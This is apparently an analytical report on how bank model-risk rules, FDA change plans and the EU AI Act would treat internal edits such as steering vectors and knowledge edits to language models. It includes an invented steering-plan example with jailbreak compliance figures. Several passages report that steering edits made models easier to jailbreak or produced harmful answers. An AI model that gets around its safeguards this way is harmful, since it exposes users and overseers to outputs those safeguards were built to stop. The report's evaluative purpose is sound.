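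Many banks buy models from vendors and adapt them, often without seeing the underlying code or data. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to validate such a model and to document, justify and evaluate any adjustments it makes. Adding a steering vector to a bought language model would be such an adjustment, but the guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Regulators refer banks to their own risk management for these systems. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

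SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 that was more specific about changes. Under SR 11-7, banks were to validate material changes to their models, although the regulators did not define "material", and to review every model at least once a year. Neither instruction appears in SR 26-2.

The regulators may yet say more about AI. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, announced that the three agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

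In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for assessing AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on what could happen if a system fails, rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, an edit to a model that can make payments would deserve more testing than the same edit to a drafting assistant. The framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

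### Three classes of change in the EU

The EU's rule is binding and much more precise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts every change to a bank's credit-risk rating systems into one of three classes. A change can qualify for a class through its effect on risk-weighted exposures or by appearing on a list.

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposures | Examples from the lists |
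|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | 1.5% or more for the whole bank, or 15% or more for the rating system | A new definition of default, a new modelling approach |
| Give at least two months' notice | 5% or more for the rating system | New data sources, a different number of rating grades |
| Notify afterwards, at least once a year | Any other change | None (this class takes whatever is left) |

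The regulation uses the word "material" only for changes that need approval. If a change meets the conditions for more than one class, the strictest class applies. A new definition of default therefore needs approval even if it leaves the bank's risk-weighted exposures unchanged. The notice period gives the supervisor time to check whether the bank has classified a change correctly.

The percentages apply only to decreases. If a change isn't on either list and raises a rating system's risk-weighted exposures by 20%, the bank can make the change before reporting it. This suits a supervisor whose main worry is that banks hold too little capital.

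To measure the effect, the bank calculates its risk-weighted exposures with the old and new models, using the same loans at the same point in time. Any difference then comes from the model, not from new lending or a change in the economy. Giving both versions of a language model the same prompts serves the same purpose. If a precise calculation isn't feasible, the bank can use a representative sample of loans.

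### A worked example

Suppose one rating system accounts for €20 billion of a bank's €400 billion in risk-weighted exposures. The bank changes the system in a way that isn't on any list.

| Change | Fall in € | Share of the rating system | Share of the bank | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fall of 8% | 1.6 billion | 8% | 0.4% | Two months' notice |
| A single fall of 16% | 3.2 billion | 16% | 0.8% | Approval |
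| The same 16% in two equal steps | 3.2 billion in total | 16% | 0.8% | Approval |

At the 8% minimum, the fall of €3.2 billion reduces the capital the bank needs by €256 million. If the two steps counted separately, the system's risk-weighted exposure would fall by 8%, from €20 billion to €18.4 billion, and then by 8.7%, to €16.8 billion. Each step would need only notice, so the bank would avoid the approval process. The regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones in this way.

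The 1.5% threshold makes no difference here, because the system's total would have to fall by €6 billion, or 30%, to reach it. It matters for rating systems that account for more than a tenth of the bank's total. If the system accounted for €100 billion, a change that lowered its total by 6% would need approval.

The ban on splitting applies only to a single change cut into pieces, so a bank can still make a series of unrelated changes, each measured against the figure just before it. Ten unrelated changes that each lowered the system's risk-weighted exposures by 4.9% would together lower them by about 39% without reaching any of the thresholds. The supervisor would learn of the changes from the bank's yearly notifications and could still step in. Comparing an edited language model only with the version just before it has the same weakness, because the damage from successive knowledge edits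 accumulates.

If a bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the highest one that might apply. For example, if a sample estimate shows a fall of 14% but the true figure could be 16%, the bank should apply for approval. Uncertainty counts against the change, as in a non-inferiority test.

An application for approval has to include the version numbers of the current and previous models and a report from the bank's independent reviewers. A bank that only gives notice of a change doesn't have to send either.

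### Why the EU wants fewer approvals

In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed requiring approval for fewer model changes. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) responds to existing rules that had produced more applications than supervisors could handle promptly. Banks and industry groups reported that some approvals had taken several years. Requiring approval too often had made the system less safe in some respects, because banks kept using models with known faults while they waited and supervisors had less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves.

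Under the draft, many changes that now need approval would need only two months' notice, unless they reach the 1.5% or 15% threshold. These changes include adding a risk factor to a model, or correcting poor data and recalibrating. During the notice period, the supervisor could still reclassify a change as material.

Fundamental redesigns would always need approval, whatever their effect on capital. One example is replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, which is harder to interpret and challenge. Another is switching from a model built on the bank's own records of defaults to one built on outside credit ratings.

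The EBA also considered using the thresholds alone. That would have cut the number of material changes over the previous three years by about 70%, which it considered unwarranted. Most of the changes that supervisors had been approving therefore did not lower risk-weighted exposures enough to reach a threshold. Some were routine, which is why the EBA wants a shorter list. But it also found that a fundamental change in how a model separates good borrowers from bad ones may affect risk-weighted exposures only at a different stage of the business cycle.

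It also rejected two other options. Lower thresholds would mostly have flagged changes that needed no follow-up. Requiring a change to both be on the list and reach a threshold would have let through changes that caused large falls in risk-weighted exposures, just because they weren't on the list.

The draft adds a separate threshold for using an existing rating system on new kinds of loans. The bank would need approval if the added loans' risk-weighted exposures came to at least 15% of the system's existing total. The concern is that even an unchanged model may work badly on borrowers unlike those it was built for.

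Banks asked the EBA to exempt various changes, including repairs ordered by a supervisor. The EBA refused, because the reason for a change doesn't determine its effects. Even a routine recalibration with the latest year's data would require notification afterwards. Some internal edits are also repairs, and the steering experiments give no reason to assume that an edit made for a good purpose has harmless side effects.

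### Changes that a total can hide

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to each of two companies. Its model assigns company A a risk weight of 50% and company B a risk weight of 100%, for a total of €150 million in risk-weighted assets. A new version swaps the two weights. The total is still €150 million, so the change reaches none of the thresholds, even though the model now rates company A as riskier than company B.

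Under the draft's rank-order test, a change needs approval if it fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across rating grades. Each bank chooses how to measure the alteration and how large it must be to count as fundamental. The existing regulation has a similar test but uses the word "significant" instead of "fundamental".

Because banks set this level themselves, a bank that wants to avoid applications can set it high, and two banks may treat the same change differently. The draft limits these problems somewhat by requiring independent reviewers inside the bank to check how it has classified a change. The bank must also tell the supervisor how the change affects the ranking and the distribution across grades.

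A related test applies to changes in how the bank identifies defaults. The bank counts every loan that the change moves into or out of default and divides by the number of defaults before the change. If 1,000 loans were in default and a new definition adds 50 and removes 50 others, the total stays the same, but the ratio is 10%. Here too, the bank sets the level at which it must seek approval.

This ratio is much like the share of changed answers, which Kübler and colleagues considered a poor measure of damage to a language model. The bank uses it more reasonably, to decide whether someone should examine a change rather than whether the model got worse.

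### Which changes count together

The EBA's draft is more specific than the existing regulation about bundling, which means assessing several modifications as one change. Modifications to a single rating system count as one change if the bank makes them at the same time, even if they are unrelated. So do modifications of the same kind made at different times. For example, a new way of estimating what the bank can recover from collateral is one change even if the bank applies it first to houses and later to offices.

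As an exception, a bank may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if splitting it makes the work more effective and efficient, and if the bank notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. This partly resembles the predetermined change plans used for medical devices, though the bank only has to notify the supervisor of its plan. In the worked example, a bank that spread the 16% fall over 18 months might be able to treat it as two changes of about 8% each and avoid applying for approval.

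When one change affects several rating systems, the bank assesses each system separately. Suppose a change at the €400 billion bank lowers five €20 billion systems by 14% each. The bank's total falls by €14 billion, or 3.5%, more than twice the 1.5% threshold. But each system lowers the total by only 0.7%, so the thresholds require notice, not approval. The EBA chose this method partly because it is simpler for banks.

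Combining modifications can also hide a large change. If a bank combines a modification that lowers a system's risk-weighted exposures by 16% with an unrelated one that raises them by 4%, the net fall is about 12%, which is below the approval threshold. The draft requires the bank to list the effect of each modification as well as the combined effect, so the supervisor could see the 16% fall.

A developer who makes several internal edits at once would also need both kinds of result, because steering vectors that work separately can interfere when combined.

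### Changes to the tests themselves

A bank can also make a model look better by weakening the tests it has to pass. At present, a change to a bank's validation methods needs approval if it alters the bank's judgement of how accurate its models are. Under the draft, a bank would have to give two months' notice of a change that clearly makes validation more lenient, such as dropping a test of predictive power without replacing it or lowering the score a model needs to pass. If the change made validation stricter, the bank could notify the supervisor afterwards.

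The EBA would therefore relax the rules for both kinds of change but keep a closer watch on those that weaken validation. It would also require advance notice if a bank changed the position or responsibilities of its validation unit, since this could reduce the unit's power to challenge the people who build the models. AI developers also have to change their tests when old ones become too easy or turn out to have errors. If a developer relaxes a test at the same time as it edits a model, a pass no longer shows that the edited model is as good as the baseline. The developer would have to run the same test, old or new, on both versions.

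The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, but it will not become law until the Commission adopts it. In July, the EU's legal database still listed a 2015 version of Regulation 529/2014 as current, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted the revision since. According to the EBA, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is also simplifying its own approval process.

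### Where the comparison with language models fails

The EU's thresholds work because a bank has one regulated output to measure, its risk-weighted exposures. The bank can measure any change to a rating system, whatever its technical form, by how much it changes that figure in euros. It knows which loans it holds and can usually run the old and new models on all of them. If a bank used a language model to score company reports and fed the scores into a rating system, it could probably measure an internal edit to the language model in the same way.

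A general-purpose language model has no single total that measures the overall effect of an edit. For example, removing the false-refusal direction from Llama 8B reduced over-refusal but made the model easier to jailbreak, and there is no agreed way to combine those two results. An average would depend on how many tests of each kind the developer included, and it could hide a large loss of safety if dozens of other scores stayed the same.

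A percentage threshold is hard to choose even for a single behaviour. If harmful answers rise from 0.5% to 1% of replies, their rate has doubled, but the share of acceptable replies has fallen by only about half a per cent. The change would exceed a 15% threshold only if the threshold applied to the harmful answers. Supervisors are also mainly concerned with one direction of change, a fall in risk-weighted exposures, whereas either a rise or a fall in refusals can be harmful.

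A developer also can't test an edited model on every prompt it will receive, and some of those prompts will come from people trying to get around its safeguards.

The lists of major changes don't transfer easily either. Bank supervisors know from long experience what can go wrong when a bank redefines default or replaces one type of model with another. With steering, the risk is much harder to judge from the type of edit. A list based on edit type would have put Cao and colleagues' insecure-code and secure-code vectors in the same class, although only the insecure-code vector produced harmful answers.

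## How do the rules for medical devices and high-risk AI handle planned changes?

Both sets of rules let a company get a change approved before making it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass, then make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems, but these rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Both approaches compare a changed product with a version already assessed for a stated use, and a general-purpose language model has no such version.

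### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise a change to a medical device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a maker retrains its AI software every few months, each retraining could require a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan then need no further application. The plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application.

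The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for AI software should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but device makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

The *description of modifications* lists each change and how the device should perform afterwards. It also covers how often the maker expects to release updates and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test.

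The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker can repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

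The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The guidance recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Ignoring sampling error, if the plan allows detection to fall by up to 2 percentage points and each update lowers it by 1.5, every update would pass against the version just before it, but the second would fail against the original.

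A similar rule applies when a manufacturer seeks clearance for another device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### What a plan can cover

A plan can cover retraining on new data to improve performance, accepting input from new sources such as a different camera, or improving performance for a particular group of patients the device already serves. The device must keep the same intended use.

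One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The maker has to show that false alarms fall significantly and, with a non-inferiority test, that the retrained model detects instability about as well as the original. If it meets both conditions, the maker can update the labelling, inform users and release the model.

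In another version of the example, retraining leaves both results unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it starts. Adding this to the device's approved uses would require a new application, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model improved its instruction following as well as its mathematics, but a plan for improving mathematics wouldn't support a claim about instruction following.

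A change can also be in the plan and still need a new submission. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the FDA would require a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

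The FDA's guidance also applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it, according to *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for device makers. The agency encourages makers of generative AI devices to discuss their plans with it before applying.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

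Under Article 3(23), a change to a system after its release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 of the AI Act describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A steering vector that an engineer adds by hand doesn't fit that description well. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes of any kind, so a provider could probably rely on that instead.

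*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), supports this reading. In one example, a vendor recalibrates a medical system under a plan declared in advance, and Schnurr concludes that this is probably not a substantial modification. He also recommends that routine updates should generally not count as substantial, which would benefit technology companies. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series the paper belongs to, although the views are Schnurr's own.

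Without a plan, it is often unclear which changes count. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could shift accuracy between demographic groups. It might also use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same. The same uncertainty would arise if a settings page let customers change the strength of a steering vector.

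A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and must have it assessed. This could apply to an employer that adds a steering vector to a hiring system it bought.

Even when the law treats an edited system as new, the new conformity assessment doesn't necessarily require repeating every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which says that a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The provider still has to know which aspects those are, which is hard to predict for steering.

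A series of small updates could also add up to a large change even if none of them is substantial. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically, but warns that the checks would add to companies' work. The FDA's comparison with the original device serves the same purpose at every update.

### When the EU rules apply

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry.

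Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* notes that the threshold for a significant change is still undefined. An internal edit could therefore bring an older system under these rules for the first time, and its provider could not be sure in advance whether it would.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, explain only which systems are high-risk. The Commission says further guidelines will cover the requirements and obligations. In June, CERRE described guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

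### When one system feeds another

An update to one AI system can pass all its own tests and still cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

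The vendor of the risk model follows an approved plan to recalibrate it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the anaesthesia and ward alarm systems may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested them on.

Suppose the ward system uses sensitive alarms for patients with a risk of at least 20%. The old risk model gave an 80-year-old patient a score of 30%, and the new one gives 18%. The new score may be more accurate, but the patient now gets less sensitive alarms. The vendor chose the 20% cut-off using the old scores, so the vendor's test results no longer show how well the alarms work.

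None of the four systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, even though the risk to patients may have changed. The AI Act also contains little guidance on how companies should tell one another about updates, according to CERRE. The FDA asks device makers to consider whether they need to test a modified device together with the equipment that supplies its inputs or uses its outputs, but this helps only if the maker knows what that equipment is.

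Language models have connected systems too, such as the classifiers that guard Claude Fable. If an edit changed how the model phrases its answers, a classifier could miss more harmful answers even if the model produced no more of them. Retesting the model alone would not detect this.

### No assessed purpose to compare against

A general-purpose chat assistant usually has no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose. CERRE concludes that the test for substantial modification can't apply to it in the same way, because there is no assessed baseline to compare a change against. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

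If a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants on such an assistant, the new purpose makes it the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model. The position is less clear when staff in a personnel department use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. An AI agent might also start doing high-risk work as part of a wider task, without anyone deciding to use it for that.

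A hiring tool has an assessed purpose, so its provider could test whether an edit to the underlying model affects how the tool ranks applicants. But the provider would first have to learn about the edit, and steering through a hook changes neither the model's name nor its weights file.

For the general-purpose model itself, the developer could use the last full evaluation as the baseline. That evaluation doesn't define an intended purpose, but it records how the model behaved on a known set of tests.

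### An illustrative plan for steering edits

The following plan illustrates how a developer who steers a model against sycophancy could adapt the FDA's approach. The 60-layer model and all the numbers are invented, and no regulator has approved such a plan.

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Reducing sycophancy, not changing refusals or safeguards |
| Making the vector | Subtracting average activations on a recorded set of questions, with no training run |
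| Permitted location | One layer between 25 and 30, only on tokens in the model's reply |
| Maximum strength | An added vector no longer than 5% of the average length of the activations at that layer |
| Combining edits | One steering vector at a time |
| Rollback | The vector stays in a separate hook, so that the developer can switch it off within an hour |

The strength limit applies to the length of αv rather than to α alone, because a developer could halve α and double the length of v without changing the edit.

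The protocol would compare the edited model with the baseline on the same prompts. Except in the last row, each limit applies to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Falls by at least 5 percentage points |
| Compliance with plain harmful requests | Rises by less than 0.3 points |
| Compliance with harmful requests under jailbreaks | Rises by less than 1 point |
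| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises by less than 2 points |
| General knowledge and coding | Each falls by less than 2 points |
| 20 tests chosen at random from the rest of the full evaluation | No significant change after Holm's correction |

The developer would run these tests at every strength it intends to use, and would use the random sample to check for side effects that the list misses. The final tests would have to use different prompts from those the developer used to choose the vector.

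Suppose an edit reduces sycophancy by 9 points. On 2,500 harmful requests with jailbreaks, the baseline complies with 100 and the edited model with 115, a rise of 0.6 points. The edited model complies with 58 requests that the baseline refused, and refuses 43 that the baseline answered. The edit fails because the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 1.3 points, above the limit of 1 point, even though an ordinary significance test would not detect a change.

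Under the FDA's approach, the developer would record the failure and not release the edit. The developer could not just retest the edit with new prompts, because an edit that is worse by exactly the permitted margin has a 5% chance of passing each time. Ten independent attempts would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

The impact assessment would list other software that reads the model's outputs or activations, including classifiers and audit tools. The developer would check its own tools and give customers with connected systems time to test the edited model before release. After release, the developer would switch off the vector if monitoring showed a rise in harmful answers or a customer reported a serious problem.

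An edit outside these limits, such as one at a higher strength or in a different layer, would need full revalidation, as would any edit made after the plan changes. The plan would apply only to the model the developer wrote it for, because side effects differ between models. Knowledge edits would need a separate plan that limits the total number of edits since the baseline and requires tests of other facts about each edited subject.

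## Do the rules for general-purpose AI models catch edits that use little compute?

The EU's compute threshold misses almost every internal edit. It applies only when a company modifies someone else's model, and a typical steering vector takes tens of millions of times less compute than the threshold. When a developer edits its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model, but developers of the most advanced models must still keep their risk assessments up to date. Whether an edit needs a full reassessment depends on what the developer has reason to believe it changed. California and New York leave that judgement largely to developers.

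### The European Commission's guidelines

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Every provider must follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also document their models, although free and open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps), the law presumes the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate and reduce that risk.

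The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, how an edit is treated depends mainly on who makes it.

| Who modifies the model | Is there a new provider? | Duties |
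|---|---|---|
| The original provider | No, it remains the same model | Keep documents up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing it |
| Another company, using more than a third of the original training compute | Yes, as a rule | Document the modification and, if the original has systemic risk, take on the systemic-risk duties too |
| Another company, using less | Normally not | None as a provider of the model |

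The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, even after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sums this up as "never a new model". The Commission took this broad approach because developers compress, merge and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell one model from the next.

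A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

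It isn't always obvious who has modified a model. If a developer lets customers adjust a steering vector through its online service, the customers choose the setting but the developer runs the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the developer would probably count as having made the edit.

The European Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since. In April 2026 its answers to common questions still gave one third. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also considers in later answers who has operational control of the modified system.

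### The numbers for an edit

Suppose a company builds a vector against sycophancy for someone else's model, which has 100 billion parameters (the weights and biases). It runs the model twice on each of 2,000 two-choice questions. At 100 tokens per run, that makes 400,000 tokens. For each token it reads, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the total is

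2 × 10¹¹ × 400,000 = 8 × 10¹⁶ operations

One third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 40 million times as much. To reach the threshold this way, the company would have to run the model on about 17 trillion tokens.

The official figure could be lower. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to "parameter updates". A vector added through a hook updates no parameters, so its compute may count as zero. If the company added the same vector to a bias instead, the 8 × 10¹⁶ operations would presumably count, even though the model would behave the same.

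Knowledge edits take more compute but also stay far below the threshold. Suppose a company makes 100 ROME edits to a model with 8 billion parameters and processes 100 million tokens to do so, mostly from a sample of Wikipedia. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, including those needed to calculate the weight changes. Even at that rate, the edits would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk is 3.3 × 10²², nearly 7,000 times higher. Yet in the benchmark by He and colleagues, 100 ROME edits destroyed the mathematical ability of a reasoning model of this size.

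### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission wanted a test that was easy to apply, because many companies need to know whether they count as providers. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so it combines both in one figure. A company can estimate it before starting work. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

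The threshold is a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A threshold of a fixed number of operations would have applied more often to companies that modify large models than to companies that modify small ones.

These rules assume that modifying a model means training it on more data. An internal edit involves little or no such training and mostly changes how the model uses what it has already learned. If a steering vector gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the knowledge came from the original training, and the compute used to learn it was already counted in the original total. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

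The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change a model significantly, but that doesn't mean one below it won't. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is still a sensible measure for some duties. A provider has to summarise its training data and respect copyright, and neither duty matters much for an edit built from 2,000 questions. Compute is less suitable for duties that concern systemic risk. The Commission says that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If anyone can download the weights, the provider would also have to foresee the effects of steering vectors built by strangers.

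### Is "significant change" the real test?

A defender of the guidelines could reply that compute is only an indicator. On this view, a company that ruins a model's ability at mathematics with 100 edits has significantly changed the model's capabilities, so it becomes the provider however little compute it used. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, also treats significant change as the core of the test. The guidelines partly support this reading, since they call for case-by-case assessment.

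But the Commission's other statements suggest that an edit below the compute threshold does not make the modifier a provider. In its answers to common questions, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. In the guidelines, it also states that a model below the 10²³ threshold that helps define a general-purpose model can still qualify if it is unusually capable, but it makes no such exception for modifications below the one-third threshold.

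Even if significant change is the legal test, the Commission hasn't explained how to measure it. In a study for its research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose either testing the original and modified models and comparing their behaviour, or predicting the difference from proxies such as compute and the amount of data. Direct testing could compare overall abilities or answers to individual questions, much like the paired tests described earlier. It would also give the same result whether the company stored a vector in a hook or a bias.

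Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they consider a legal and policy decision. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning, or most knowledge editing, can change a model. That makes proxies hard to rely on, but with direct testing, a small company would have to evaluate a model extensively just to find out whether it was a provider.

The reply is therefore right about the wording of the guidelines, but it gives little practical protection. A company that steers someone else's model can cite the Commission's published answers to conclude that it isn't a provider.

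### What the Code of Practice requires

For a developer that edits its own model, the relevant rule is the duty to assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, not the one-third threshold. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how to do this. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

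Measure 1.2 sets two levels of testing. Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify. Depending on the results, they then test more widely or start the full process. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. Internal edits aren't among the examples, but a signatory could make them a trigger point.

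In the full process, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and usually involves outside evaluators. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories may reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so the full process after an edit can be smaller than full revalidation.

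Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends the AI Office a report on it. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe each version on the market or in use, including differences in risks and safeguards. A steered model would presumably count as a version even if its weights file is unchanged, so the AI Office could learn of an edit that a check of the file would miss.

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory could use this list to set limits for edits in advance, for example by stating that the explanation no longer holds if an edit raises the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests under jailbreaks by more than 1 percentage point.

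### When an edit triggers the full process

Suppose a signatory steers its most capable model against sycophancy. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), "such as through further post-training". Post-training is only an example, so steering could also count, and the measure sets no minimum amount of compute.

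On a strict reading, any material change in a propensity triggers the full process, so an edit that successfully reduced sycophancy would qualify. On a narrower reading, the change must also weaken the case for accepting the risks. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the chapter lists material changes only as examples of grounds for doubting that case. Signatories are also supposed to interpret the chapter's terms in light of systemic risk, and a less sycophantic model isn't normally more dangerous.

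Under the narrower reading, the answer depends on the edit's side effects, but the signatory has to judge whether it has grounds for concern before running the tests that would reveal those effects. Li and colleagues' safety audit of steering provides some grounds, although the signatory could object that the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters. The obvious way to settle this would be to run lighter tests, including jailbreaks, on the signatory's own model.

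The deadline also depends on what the signatory knows. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the signatory must finish the full process before releasing the change. If it discovers side effects only after release, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. A signatory that tests less beforehand could therefore release an edit sooner, although it must still keep running lighter evaluations, which limits this advantage.

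Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to update the report for their most capable models, and repeat the full process behind it, at least every six months. A signatory can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed. The word "materially" doesn't appear in this exemption, so an edit that reduced sycophancy would rule it out. The edited model would then go through the full process within six months, unless the signatory was about to release a more capable model or could show that the edited one was "similarly safe or safer".

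An edit can also be a safeguard, such as a steering vector that strengthens refusals of requests about weapons. The chapter requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks, so the signatory would have to test the vector against jailbreaks as well as ordinary requests.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare one version of a model with another. The baseline can serve as the "safe reference model" if it has completed the full process, its risks were acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. The edited version must then meet three conditions for each systemic risk.

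The failed edit from the previous section shows how this might work. Its vector reduced sycophancy, but the share of successful jailbreaks rose by 0.6 percentage points.

| Condition | The edited model |
|---|---|
| The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise | Probably met, since the vector adds no tools or knowledge |
| Scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the baseline's, apart from negligible error and minor rises that don't materially add to the risk | Met if scores on, say, biology and hacking tests stay the same |
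| No known difference could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk | Unclear, because of the extra jailbreaks |

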